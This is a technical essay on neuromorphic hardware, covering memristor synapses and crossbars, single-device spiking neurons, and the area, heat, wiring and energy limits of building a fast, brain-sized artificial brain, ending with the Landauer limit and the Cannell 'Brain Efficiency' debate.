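Researchers have made single devices that fire like neurons and others that store the strength of a synapse, some of them less than 100 nm across. To work in a network, these devices need other parts, which are often much larger than the devices themselves. Replacing synapses with single devices would save far more space than replacing neurons, because synapses took up more than 98% of the silicon in the earlier estimate for a whole brain.

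### How a memristor stores a connection strength

A typical memristor is a thin insulating layer between two metal electrodes. *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* describes a type whose insulator contains ions that can move. A voltage pushes the ions through the layer, which changes its resistance. If the ions stay in place when the voltage stops, the device keeps its new resistance without power. A much smaller voltage can then be used to measure the resistance without changing it.

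Phase-change devices store a resistance in a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A strong, short pulse of current melts the material, which then cools into a glass because it has no time to crystallise. A weaker, longer pulse crystallises some of it again, so the resistance can also take values in between.

Memristors are attractive mainly because they can hold these in-between resistances. A memristor with 32 distinguishable resistances stores five bits, while a six-transistor SRAM cell stores one.

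*RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* lists several properties that an artificial synapse must have at the same time in order to learn, including many levels of connection strength, low power use, long-lasting memory, and steps of equal size up and down. Equal steps are important because learning consists of many small corrections. If each upward pulse changes the device more than each downward pulse, a hundred of each will leave the connection stronger when it should be unchanged.

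### How a crossbar multiplies and adds

A crossbar is a set of parallel wires (the rows) crossing over another set (the columns), with a memristor at each crossing. The rows carry the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor is its conductance G times the voltage V. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. The current at the end of column *j* is therefore

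I_j = G_1j · V_1 + G_2j · V_2 + … + G_nj · V_n

Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0 volts, and the memristors in one column have conductances of 10, 5 and 20 microsiemens. They pass 1, 1 and 0 microamperes, so the column carries 2 microamperes. A digital chip would fetch the three strengths from memory, multiply three times and add twice. The crossbar does all this in one step, for every column at the same time. A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in that step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often use a pair of memristors for each connection and subtract one current from the other.

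A crossbar avoids both losses that Mead found in 1990, because the connection strengths never travel along a wire to a processor and one device does the work of thousands of transistors. A neuron at the end of each column can collect the current and fire. *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications* points out that the number of spikes is then proportional to the current.

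### How one device can fire

Many single-device neurons combine a capacitor with a material that switches abruptly and then recovers:

1. Incoming current charges a capacitor connected across the device, which is still insulating.
2. At an upper threshold voltage, the device suddenly starts to conduct.
3. The capacitor discharges through it, producing a spike.
4. At a lower threshold voltage, the device becomes insulating again and the cycle can restart.

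The material in a Mott device is an insulator because its electrons repel each other strongly enough to keep them from moving freely. Current through the device heats the material until the electrons can move and it starts to conduct. This happens at 68°C in vanadium dioxide and at a much higher temperature in niobium dioxide.

Diffusive memristors work much like the silver sulphide switch that Prati describes: a thread of silver or copper forms under a voltage and dissolves when the voltage is removed. A phase-change neuron adds up its inputs by crystallising a little with each pulse, until it conducts well enough to trigger a spike. It doesn't reset by itself, so another circuit has to melt it.

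Fang, Wang and colleagues review all three types, along with neurons made from transistors, in *Recent progress on artificial spiking neurons based on emerging electronic devices* (2026). They argue that ordinary transistors and diodes lack the subtle nonlinear behaviour of neurons, so engineers need complex circuits that use a lot of energy and hardware to imitate even simple functions. This is a good reason to try new materials. But many published measurements cover only the device, not a complete neuron ready to connect to a crossbar, so it is harder to judge how much energy and hardware a working machine would save.

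### Niobium and vanadium devices, 2020 and 2021

Kumar, Williams and Wang (2020), in *Third-order nanocircuit elements for neuromorphic engineering*, came closest to putting a whole neuron into one device. In theory, a realistic spike requires at least three physical quantities that change over time and affect one another, such as temperature and stored charge. Nobody had previously shown all three in a single isolated device. According to Passive Components' *Nanometers-thin Niobium Oxide (NbO2) Memristor Can Bring Breakthrough to Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, their device is less than 100 nm across and has a built-in capacitor and resistor.

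By changing the voltage, the researchers produced about 15 firing patterns, including steady, bursting and chaotic ones. Williams says in Texas A&M University's *New brain cell-like nanodevices work together to identify mutations in viruses* (2020) that imitating a neuron would otherwise take hundreds of transistors. The team then connected several devices to solve a simplified version of a problem in genetics, reconstructing a mutant virus from short fragments of its genes. The network reached an answer within a few microseconds. Texas A&M University puts the number of devices at 24, but Williams's own account, in The Next Web's *How brain-like circuits could push computing power to the next level* (2020), puts it at 20.

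The network had no transistors. Its neurons were compact because their parts were built in, but its synapses were still separate components with programmable capacitances. Finding the right material and structure had also taken five years.

In 2021, a group at the University of California San Diego made a vanadium dioxide device to sit at the end of a crossbar column. Its output stays flat until the input current passes a threshold and then rises in proportion, instead of spiking. Most software neural networks use the same rule. The input current heats a nanowire, which heats a 50 nm gap of vanadium dioxide underneath.

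The active gap is 50 nm long, but the whole device covers 0.64 square micrometres, the area of a square 800 nm on a side. That is about 1,500 times smaller than the analogue transistor circuit the group compared it with, and 450 times smaller than a digital one. The device responded in 61 nanoseconds and used 200 picojoules, ten times as much energy as the digital circuit. The group projected that a better heater and less stray capacitance could cut the energy to 0.64 picojoules. The device showed no wear after 5,000 cycles, and other researchers have reported more than 10 billion cycles for vanadium dioxide.

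To test the device in a network, the group put 44 copies on one chip and a 16-by-16 crossbar of synapses on another. The two chips detected edges in a picture, but a circuit board had to connect them and hold a load resistor for each neuron, which made the working system far larger than its devices combined.

### Two neurons from 2025

One way to avoid needing new materials is to use an ordinary transistor in a way it wasn't designed for. Mario Lanza's group at the National University of Singapore did this with an effect that engineers had treated as a fault. At a high enough voltage, electrons crossing the channel hit atoms hard enough to free more electrons, and the current rises in an avalanche. *Single-transistor-based electronic neurons and synapses* explains that the result depends on the resistance between the silicon under the channel (the bulk) and its terminal. With one setting,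 the avalanche produces a spike and then dies away, so the transistor acts as a neuron. With another, charge stays trapped in the insulator under the gate and changes the transistor's resistance, so it acts as a synapse.

A second transistor sets the bulk resistance, so the full two-transistor cell can be either a neuron or a synapse. As a synapse, it lasted more than 100,000 cycles. That may be enough for a network that is trained once, but a synapse that changed once a second would reach 100,000 changes in about 28 hours.

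Lanza (2026) reports that every cell worked and that the cells varied very little, which is the best result of any device here. But the group used a 180 nm process, according to eeNews Europe's *Single transistor used to implement neuromorphic behaviour*. The newest transistors have a gate wrapped around a thin channel and no comparable bulk underneath, so it isn't obvious that the same method would work in them.

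The other neuron of 2025, from Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California, has one diffusive memristor, one transistor and one resistor. Silver ions moving in the memristor let the neuron add up inputs, forget old ones, fire at a threshold, fire more easily after recent activity, and behave slightly randomly. The transistor connects it to the next neuron, and its stray capacitance helps create the pause after a spike. AllMind AI's *A spiking artificial neuron based on one diffusive memristor* puts the energy at picojoules per spike and mentions that attojoules, a million times less, may be possible in the future.

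USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) reports that the group stacked the parts vertically, so that the neuron takes up the space of one transistor. But the area per transistor varies widely between chips. The 180 nm neuromorphic chip that Qiao and colleagues built averages 4.2 square micrometres per transistor, while a dense "2 nm" logic cell averages about 0.004, a thousand times less. A neuron the size of a laboratory transistor therefore won't necessarily be as small as a transistor made by TSMC.

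Yang says silver is not readily compatible with ordinary chipmaking, so the group will have to look for other ions. He also says electrons are better for pure speed, but he prefers ions because he thinks they suit the way a brain learns. His device is therefore stronger evidence for small, efficient artificial brains than for very fast ones.

### A complete cell in 2026

Bersano, Masserey and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons*, built vanadium dioxide devices directly on top of silicon transistors. They kept the temperature below 430°C, and the transistors still worked afterwards, although their contact resistance rose tenfold. The artificial neurons fired up to 410,000 times a second, or once every 2.4 microseconds, an interval about 400 times shorter than a nerve cell's one-millisecond spike. The memristor used 18 picojoules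 per spike. The group also coupled two of the neurons through a transistor.

The active part of the memristor covers 6 square micrometres. Each memristor connects to four transistors in parallel, and one transistor the group measured has a channel 30 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres long. Four channels of that size would cover 240 square micrometres, 40 times the active area of the memristor.

The capacitor was the measuring cable and oscilloscope, which supplied 50 picofarads from off the chip. Qiao and Indiveri allowed 50 square micrometres for 0.9 picofarads. At that density, a 50-picofarad capacitor would cover about 2,800 square micrometres, over 460 times the area of the memristor.

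A finished chip would use a much smaller capacitor, which would also make the neuron faster. If energy and time both fell in proportion to capacitance, a neuron with a one-picofarad capacitor would spike about 20 million times a second, using 0.4 picojoules per spike. The capacitor would still be nine times the size of the memristor. Temperature is another concern, because many processors run hotter than 68°C, and above that temperature vanadium dioxide would conduct all the time.

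*A Voltage-controlled MTJ-CMOS Neuron Emulating Tunable Izhikevich-Inspired Dynamics* (2026) reports a lower energy, 0.145 picojoules per spike. Its neuron combines transistors with a magnetic tunnel junction, a pair of magnetic layers whose resistance depends on whether they are magnetized in the same direction. The researchers measured the magnetic device but simulated the 22 nm circuit around it, so the energy figure is for a design rather than a finished neuron.

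| Device | Size of the device | What the cell also needs | Energy | Number joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium dioxide, 2020 | Under 100 nm | Separate programmable connections | – | 20 or 24 |
| Vanadium dioxide with heater, 2021 | 0.64 µm² | Load resistor | 200 pJ per operation | 44 on a chip, used with a 16 × 16 crossbar |
| Standard transistor, 2025 | One transistor, 180 nm process | A second transistor | – | – |
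| Diffusive memristor, 2025 | One memristor | Transistor and resistor, stacked | Picojoules per spike | – |
| Vanadium dioxide on silicon, 2026 | 6 µm² | Four transistors and a capacitor | 18 pJ per spike | 2 |
| Magnetic junction, 2026 | – | Transistor circuit, simulated | 0.145 pJ per spike | – |

### Why a smaller device may not make a smaller neuron

Mott devices should improve as they shrink, because a smaller piece of material takes less energy to heat. *Biologically plausible and scalable VO2 active memristor neurons* says that a vanadium dioxide device measuring only tens of nanometres can switch within a picosecond, using femtojoules. But as in ordinary analogue neurons, the device's switching speed doesn't set the speed of the neuron. Bersano and colleagues' neurons took more than a million times longer than a picosecond between spikes, because the capacitor needed time to charge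 and discharge.

The capacitor also has a minimum size. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zeroing in on biological computing* explains that the capacitance must exceed the stray capacitance of the wires, or the wires will determine the neuron's behaviour. A wire 100 micrometres long, with a typical 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, has a stray capacitance of 20 femtofarads. A capacitor that merely matched it would cover about 1.1 square micrometres at Qiao and Indiveri's density, more than 100 times the area of a device 100 nm on a side.

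Javier del Valle and colleagues in San Diego proposed using heat instead of stored charge to carry a neuron's state, so the neuron would not need a capacitor. This might allow much smaller neurons, but designers would have to keep closely packed devices from warming each other.

### Stray currents and weak voltages

Crossbars have problems of their own, and some of them get worse as the wires shrink. One is current that takes the wrong path. Suppose you want to read one memristor in a 100 by 100 crossbar, with the other wires left unconnected. Current can also flow through the 99 other memristors in the same row, then through the 9,801 memristors that are in neither the chosen row nor the chosen column, and finally through the 99 others in the chosen column. If every memristor has resistance R, the detour has a resistance of

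R/99 + R/9,801 + R/99 ≈ R/49

The detour therefore carries 49 times as much current as the memristor you want to read. Holding all the wires at fixed voltages prevents most of this stray current while the crossbar multiplies, but engineers still have to program each memristor without disturbing its neighbours, so they commonly put a transistor at each crossing as a switch. The synapse takes up at least as much space as that transistor, however small the memristor is.

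The wires also lose voltage along their length. If a row has *n* memristors of resistance R, and each short piece of wire between them has resistance *r*, the fraction of the voltage that reaches the last one is roughly

1 / cosh(*n* · √(*r*/R))

If we ignore losses in the columns, the last memristor in a row of 256 gets 26% less voltage than it should when each memristor has a resistance of 100,000 ohms and each piece of wire between them has a resistance of one ohm. Halving every dimension of the wires doubles their resistance, which raises the loss to 42%. With the original wires, cutting the row to 128 memristors would reduce the loss to about 8%, while keeping all 256 but raising each one's resistance to a million ohms would reduce it to about 3%. But smaller crossbars need more circuits around their edges, and higher resistances make the currents smaller and harder to measure.

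### Imprecise memristors

Memristors vary more than transistors. *DVA-Neurons* (2026) lists this variation among the main problems of new devices, along with low manufacturing yields and the difficulty of adding control circuits. In Bersano and colleagues' experiment, only a little over half of the devices fell into a narrow group with low thresholds. The researchers attribute much of the spread to uneven resistance in the film, which consists of crystal grains 50 to 100 nm wide. Their device has room for roughly a thousand grains, so differences between grains partly average out. A device 100 nm across might contain only one or two, and would probably vary more.

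The San Diego group simulated how imprecise parts affect a network that reads handwritten digits. A small network that learned on the simulated hardware reached 97.5% accuracy with ideal parts, 94% with the group's neurons, and 84% when it also used memristor synapses with about five bits of precision. A larger network that learned in software, and was then loaded into the simulated hardware, lost much less accuracy, reaching 98.4% against 99.1% with ideal parts. Memristors therefore already look good enough to run some trained networks, but an artificial brain that kept learning would need better ones.

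### The circuits around the edge

The neurons or converters at the end of the columns can take up more space than the crossbar. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) describes a neuron for memristor synapses that covers 906 square micrometres at 130 nm. A square neuron of that area would be about 30 micrometres wide, as wide as 30 columns spaced one micrometre apart. Designers can stretch the neuron into a long strip or let several columns share it, but a shared neuron must process the columns one at a time.

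Networks that don't use spikes usually need converters to turn each column's current into a digital number. The digital circuit in the San Diego comparison takes up 289 square micrometres per column, plus 86,000 square micrometres for a part that the columns share. For a 256 by 256 crossbar, the total is 160,000 square micrometres. If each memristor and its transistor took up 0.2 square micrometres, the crossbar would cover 13,000 square micrometres. Making the synapses ten times smaller would then cut the combined area of the crossbar and the circuit by about 7%.

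Converters also use a lot of energy, and *2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* warns that comparisons must include that energy and account for how much of the array a network actually uses. The best argument for single-device neurons is that they could replace these converters, which keep a crossbar from being compact. At 0.64 square micrometres each, 256 of the San Diego neurons would cover only 164 square micrometres, not counting their load resistors. Single-device neurons would save little area on a large chip where synapses take up most of the space.

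### From a crossbar to a brain

Arrays of synapses are already far larger than the networks of single-device neurons. *Spintronic Neuromorphic Hardware Using Domain Wall-Based Neurons and Quantized Synapses* (2026) cites a phase-change network with 165,000 synapses. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* describes a 2019 chip by Kataeva and colleagues with 2.4 million memristors, and larger ones may well exist now. But Loihi 2 can hold 50 times as many synapses as Kataeva's chip in ordinary SRAM, and matching the brain's 100 trillion would take more than 40 million of Kataeva's chips.

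The possible saving in area is still very large. If each memristor, including the gap to the next one, took up a square 100 nm on a side, 100 trillion of them would cover one square metre, compared with 300 square metres for the same number of Qiao and Indiveri's synapses.

A crossbar has a memristor for every possible connection between its rows and columns, whether the network uses it or not. A cubic millimetre of brain has about 64,000 neurons, and a crossbar that could connect each of them to all the others would need 4.1 billion memristors. That is 55 times the number of synapses there, even if every synapse were local. The whole brain would then need about 55 square metres of crossbars.

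That is still much better than 300, but it assumes no transistors at the crossings. With cells of 0.2 square micrometres, the total would be about 1,100 square metres, more than the transistor circuits the memristors were supposed to replace would need. Designers could waste fewer crossings by using many small crossbars for groups of closely connected neurons, but they would then need more edge circuits and more wiring between the groups. Stacking would also help, and researchers have already made five-layer structures of 100 nm memristors. But a stack only saves much space if each layer doesn't need its own transistors.

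## Heat and wiring in a machine the size of a brain

Stacking layers of synapses would save space, but each layer produces heat. An artificial brain's power use rises in proportion to both the number of its synapses and its speed. Drexler and Kurzweil expected gains in both, but at a given power, more of one means less of the other. Shrinking the machine also leaves less surface for heat to escape through.

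### What each spike can cost

Call the arrival of one spike at one synapse an event. Then

power = number of synapses × events per second at each synapse × energy per event

Suppose a machine has 10^14 synapses, each with one event per second, and each event uses 10 picojoules. The machine draws 1 kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. If it runs a million times faster, each synapse has a million events per second, and the machine draws 1 gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

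The same formula gives the energy available per event at a fixed power. Twenty watts divided by 10^14 events per second is 0.2 picojoules per event. With a millionfold speed-up, 20 watts allows only 0.2 attojoules per event.

| Energy per event | Power at the brain's pace | Power at a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanojoule | 100 kW | 100 GW |
| 10 picojoules | 1 kW | 1 GW |
| 0.2 picojoules | 20 W | 20 MW |
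| 0.2 attojoules | 20 µW | 20 W |

One event per second is only a round number. Mead assumed ten, which would make every power in the table ten times higher.

Existing machines are near the top row. Hala Point uses about 1 nanojoule per event, calculated from its maximum power, synapse count and twentyfold speed-up. *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (Indiveri, Linares-Barranco and colleagues, 2013) gives design figures for BrainScaleS of 67 million synapses, a speed-up of 10,000 and about 1 kilowatt per wafer. That works out to 1.5 nanojoules per event if all the synapses fit on one wafer. Both results include the power that idle circuits use, so a synapse circuit on its own would use less energy per event.

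Software on ordinary computers has done far worse. Indiveri and colleagues also describe an IBM simulation with 1.37 × 10^14 synapses, slightly more than a brain has. It used 7.9 megawatts on a supercomputer and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would have taken about 12 gigawatts.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least energy that erasing a bit can use. Before the erasure, a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between the two starting states to vanish, so it has to pass into the random motion of the surroundings, as heat. The minimum is

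E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2.

If each event erased one bit at the Landauer limit, a brain's worth of events would use 0.3 microwatts, or 0.3 watts at a millionfold speed-up. The limit therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's machine, but this doesn't show that the machine is practical, because a switch that used so little energy would be useless.

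A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier of height E, and heat sometimes pushes it over the barrier into the wrong state. The chance of this is roughly exp(−E/kT) each time the switch could fail. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance is one half. Cutting it to one in a thousand takes a barrier of about 7 kT, ten times the limit, and cutting it to one in 10^20 takes about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10^-19 joules.

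A brain sped up a millionfold would have 10^20 events per second. If each event used one switch, and the whole machine could tolerate only about one error per second, the switches alone would use up the 0.2 attojoules per event that a 20-watt budget allows. A brain-like network can probably tolerate far more errors than that, as Boahen argues, but each event also takes more than one switch.

Ho and colleagues estimate the practical minimum for a transistor at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. Logic gates in modern chips use 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit. Most of this energy goes into charging the gate and the attached wire to about 0.7 volts, and leakage keeps engineers from lowering the voltage much further.

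### Moving a signal costs more than computing with it

These are Ho and colleagues' figures for modern chips, next to the 0.2 picojoules, or 200 femtojoules, that a 20-watt brain can spend on an event:

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) | Share of a 200 fJ budget |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 | 0.05 to 50% |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 | 75% |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 | 3 times |
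| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 to 50 times |
| Fetching one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 | 25 times |

Within the budget, a chip can do a 16-bit calculation but can't fetch even one bit of a synapse's strength from a separate memory chip. This supports Mead's case for storing the strength where the circuit uses it.

Wires use so much energy because they have to be charged along their whole length. A wire on a chip has a capacitance C of about 200 femtofarads per millimetre. To send a spike, the circuit raises the wire to a voltage V and lets it fall again, which uses CV², or about 100 femtojoules per millimetre at 0.7 volts. The capacitance per millimetre hardly depends on the size of the wire. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022.

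At the brain's pace, the energy available for one event is therefore enough for about 2 millimetres of wire. With a millionfold speed-up and the same 20 watts, it is enough for 2 nanometres, the width of about ten silicon atoms. This calculation is slightly too strict, because the synapses that receive a neuron's spikes can share most of the wire. If each neuron pools the energy for its 1,160 or so synapses, it has enough for 2.4 metres of wire at the brain's pace, but at a millionfold speed-up it has only 2.4 micrometres with which to reach more than a thousand other neurons.

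Halving the length of every part of a machine also halves the length of its wires and the energy needed to send a signal. Adding neurons makes the wires longer, so each signal takes more energy. If neurons connect at random across a flat chip, the average wire length grows as the square root of the number of neurons, so a hundred times more neurons need wires ten times longer. In a solid block, it grows as the cube root, so the wires become only 4.6 times longer. Connecting neurons mostly to their neighbors, as Mead recommended, slows this growth in both cases.

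If each of a human brain's 86 billion neurons took up one square of a flat chip, the chip would be 293,000 squares wide. If each took up a cube of the same width in a solid block, the block would be only 4,400 cubes wide, so a wire across it would be 66 times shorter.

Links between chips limit speed as well as power. Indiveri and colleagues sketch a board of 100 chips, each with a million neurons, and call communication the bottleneck in such systems. The links could carry about 400 spikes per second for each neuron. If neurons fired once a second and every spike made one hop to a neighbouring chip, a speed-up of 400 would fill the links. If each spike needed ten hops, a speed-up of 40 would fill them.

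### What stacking does to heat

If engineers cut a flat chip into *n* equal pieces and stack them, the stack is √*n* times narrower than the chip, so its longest wires are about √*n* times shorter. But all the heat leaves through a footprint *n* times smaller. Even if the wires used all the energy, and all of them became √*n* times shorter, each square centimetre of footprint would have to carry √*n* times more heat. A stack of 100 layers would save up to 90% of the wiring energy, but each square centimetre would still have to carry at least ten times more heat.

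Heat from the inner layers also has to pass through other layers to get out. If engineers cool the stack from one side only, the temperature difference across it grows as the square of the number of layers. If each layer is pure silicon, 100 micrometres thick, and produces 150 watts per square centimetre, the difference is about 50°C for ten layers and about 200°C for twenty. The difference is larger in real stacks, because the insulating and bonding materials between layers conduct heat poorly.

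Heat is one reason stacks today usually have one layer of logic and several of memory. The *Minitherms3D* programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to make stacks of high-power logic possible by cutting their overall thermal resistance more than threefold. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Teledyne, HRL move forward on scalable thermal management and heat dissipation* (2026), two companies have finished the first phase, which covered three layers producing 4 kilowatts in total. They are now working on five layers producing 6.8 kilowatts, which one company expects to finish in August 2027 and the other in January 2028.

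Hot spots make the task harder than it would be if the heat were spread evenly. A silicon layer 100 micrometres thick can keep a spot one millimetre square within 10°C of its surroundings only if the spot produces no more than about 200 watts per square centimetre. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the programme has to handle spots above 1,000 watts per square centimetre.

Getting the heat away from the outside of the stack is also difficult. With current methods, each kilowatt makes the stack's surface about 30°C hotter than the part that releases the heat. At 6.8 kilowatts, the difference would be about 200°C. A threefold improvement would reduce it to about 70°C.

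Five layers is very few for an artificial brain. To be the size of a real one, it would need to stack Qiao and Indiveri's 300 square metres of synapses in layers 4.5 micrometres thick. Heat need not be a problem at the brain's speed, since 1 kilowatt spread over 300 square metres is only a third of a milliwatt per square centimetre. If the machine ran a million times faster, each layer would produce over 300 watts per square centimetre, with thousands of other layers above and below it.

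### The mug and the best coolers of 2026

Drexler's mug-sized machine produces 15 megawatts of heat. If its volume is 300 cubic centimetres, that is 50 kilowatts per cubic centimetre.

Engineers have come close to this on single chips by etching tiny water channels into the silicon. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics with a coefficient of performance* (2026), from the Korean university KAIST, describes a test chip that room-temperature water kept below 100°C while removing more than 2,000 watts per square centimetre. The chip and its cooler were together 880 micrometres thick, so the water removed about 23 kilowatts per cubic centimetre of the device, nearly half of what the mug needs. Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*, reports that a group at Peking University removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre with only 0.9 watts of pumping power.

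Removing 15 megawatts of heat at the KAIST rate takes 7,500 square centimetres of cooled chip. Stacked without gaps, these chips would fill 660 cubic centimetres, or a little over two mugs. Drexler's picture of boiling water rushing through a block of sapphire looks less fanciful now than it did in 1986.

But both groups cooled only single chips. A solid block of electronics would also need pipes to carry water to and from thousands of channels. Drexler's machine needs 50 litres of water a second, which would move through a pipe 5 centimetres wide at about 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour. revcomp.info's *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists a proposal by Drexler for "fractal plumbing" that would remove 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. That is more than three times the Peking figure, but it comes from a design that has not been demonstrated.

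The KAIST figure also gives a rough upper limit on speed. If cooling this good filled the volume of a human brain, with no space lost to pipes, it could remove about 31 megawatts. A machine that used 1 nanojoule per event, as today's do, could then run about 300 times faster than a brain. At 10 picojoules the limit would be about 31,000 times, and at the brain's 0.2 picojoules about 1.5 million. The best cooling could therefore just about support Drexler's millionfold speed-up, but only if artificial synapses become thousands of times more efficient than they are in current machines.

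His smaller design, of less than a cubic centimetre, would produce 150 megawatts at ten million times the brain's speed and the same energy per event. That is over 6,000 times more heat per unit volume than KAIST removed. The shorter wires would reduce the heat, but probably not by enough.

### How much efficiency silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule an ideal conventional processor could do. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

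energy per operation = (number of switches × energy per switch) + (number of wires × length × capacitance per unit length × V²)

The researchers began with a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. About a tenth of them switch during an operation, so at least 30 transistors switch, though control circuits could raise that number to 3,000. Each transistor that switches also charges a wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Nobody knows the right values within these ranges, so the researchers had a computer draw many random combinations.

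The central estimate for an ideal processor was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, if a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The results vary by about a factor of five in each direction, so the room left for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

If the efficiency of graphics chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has in the past, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. Better manufacturing alone would take around half a century. TSMC's new processes cut power by 25 to 30% per generation, so an improvement that large would take 15 to 19 generations at three years each. Rabaey writes that the energy needed for a computation is leveling off as chips shrink. Most of the remaining gains will probably have to come from better design.

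A thousandfold speed-up over the brain at 20 watts is very optimistic for a conventional digital machine. It assumes that each event takes just one ideal 4-bit operation, which would use about 0.2 femtojoules, a thousandth of the energy available per event in a 20-watt brain. But this estimate mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic circuit, not the longer ones that bring data to it. An AI chip can fetch a number once and use it in many multiplications, while a spiking network typically uses a synapse's strength once and then needs a different one.

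Ho and colleagues also exclude from their estimate the designs that people most often propose for artificial brains: analogue circuits, memristors that compute inside the memory, and carbon nanotubes. Those might do better than 207-fold, though nobody has built a large machine that does.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. A circuit that adds 3 and 5 and outputs only 8 loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A circuit that outputs both 3 and 8 keeps that information, because subtracting 3 from 8 gives 5. Reversible computers use only steps that can be undone in this way, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the energy they use.

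To benefit, the circuits must also recover the energy that they put on gates and wires. An ordinary circuit connects a wire to the full supply voltage at once, and loses ½CV² as heat. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time *t*, the loss is about

(RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance, and *t* is much longer than RC. A rise that takes 100 times RC loses 1% of CV² instead of 50%. The circuit can then return most of the stored energy to the supply when the voltage falls.

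The saving depends on running the circuit slowly. If it runs ten times faster, each operation loses ten times as much energy and there are ten times as many operations per second, so the power rises a hundredfold. Reversible computing therefore suits a large, slow, cool machine better than a small, fast one, but it could still be of some use in a fast brain. At a millionfold speed-up, a millisecond of brain activity takes a nanosecond. If RC were one picosecond, a circuit could still fit ten gradual steps of 100 picoseconds into that nanosecond.

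Neurons are also hard to make reversible, because a spike carries no record of which inputs caused it. A reversible neuron would have to keep that record and later run the calculation backwards to clear it, which takes extra memory and time. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to substantially rework their circuits so that signals arrived together. Reversible computing is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though it is a good reason not to treat the 207-fold figure as a law of nature.

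### Is the brain already near the limit?

The brain uses 0.2 picojoules per event, about 70 million times the Landauer limit. If most of that energy is wasted, hardware could become as efficient as a brain and then keep improving for a long time. If the brain needs nearly all of it, an artificial brain with the same power supply could never be much faster than a real one.

Jacob Cannell defends the second view in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay that readers of the forum LessWrong argued about for more than a year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about a million times short of the limit. Cannell thinks this estimate wrongly compares a synapse to a switch. A synapse does an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and most of the energy in any such machine goes into the wiring anyway.

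Cannell assumes that a fast, reliable bit takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), which is 56 times the Landauer limit, and that sending it along a wire takes that much energy for every nanometre or so. On these assumptions, 0.2 picojoules is enough to send a bit along about 1.25 millimetres of wire. The factor of 70 million no longer looks wasteful, because it is the energy needed for reliability multiplied by the distance that signals have to travel.

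*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this. It argues that multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not take more energy than erasing the 16 input bits, which is about 0.3 electronvolts. Cannell replied that this estimate leaves out both reliability and wiring. Other critics objected to calculating a minimum energy for each nanometre of wire. They said the Landauer limit applies to each erased bit, and a signal does not erase and rewrite a bit at every nanometre of a wire.

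The critics seem right about the physics. Cannell's rule gives 160 femtojoules per millimetre, fairly close to the roughly 100 that a real wire uses at 0.7 volts, but the real figure depends on capacitance and voltage, and engineers can change both. In their most optimistic case, Ho and colleagues allow for a supply of 0.1 volts and a tenth of today's capacitance, which together would cut the energy almost 500-fold without reversible computing. Packing the parts more closely would shorten the wires and cut the energy further.

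Neurons also seem somewhat wasteful. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases thousands of molecules and lets in ions that the cell then has to pump back out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, notes how much complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along an axon, and expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit.

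Cannell's claim is narrower than some of the replies assumed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes it as a claim about a fundamental physical frontier, but Cannell has said repeatedly that it covers only conventional, irreversible computers, and that a reversible one could in principle beat the brain. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the 2023 announcement of the contest, therefore found the appeal to reversible computing unconvincing. On the narrow reading, Cannell has a good point about current chips, which use most of their energy on wires and are still much less efficient than a brain, but he has not shown that chips must stay that way.

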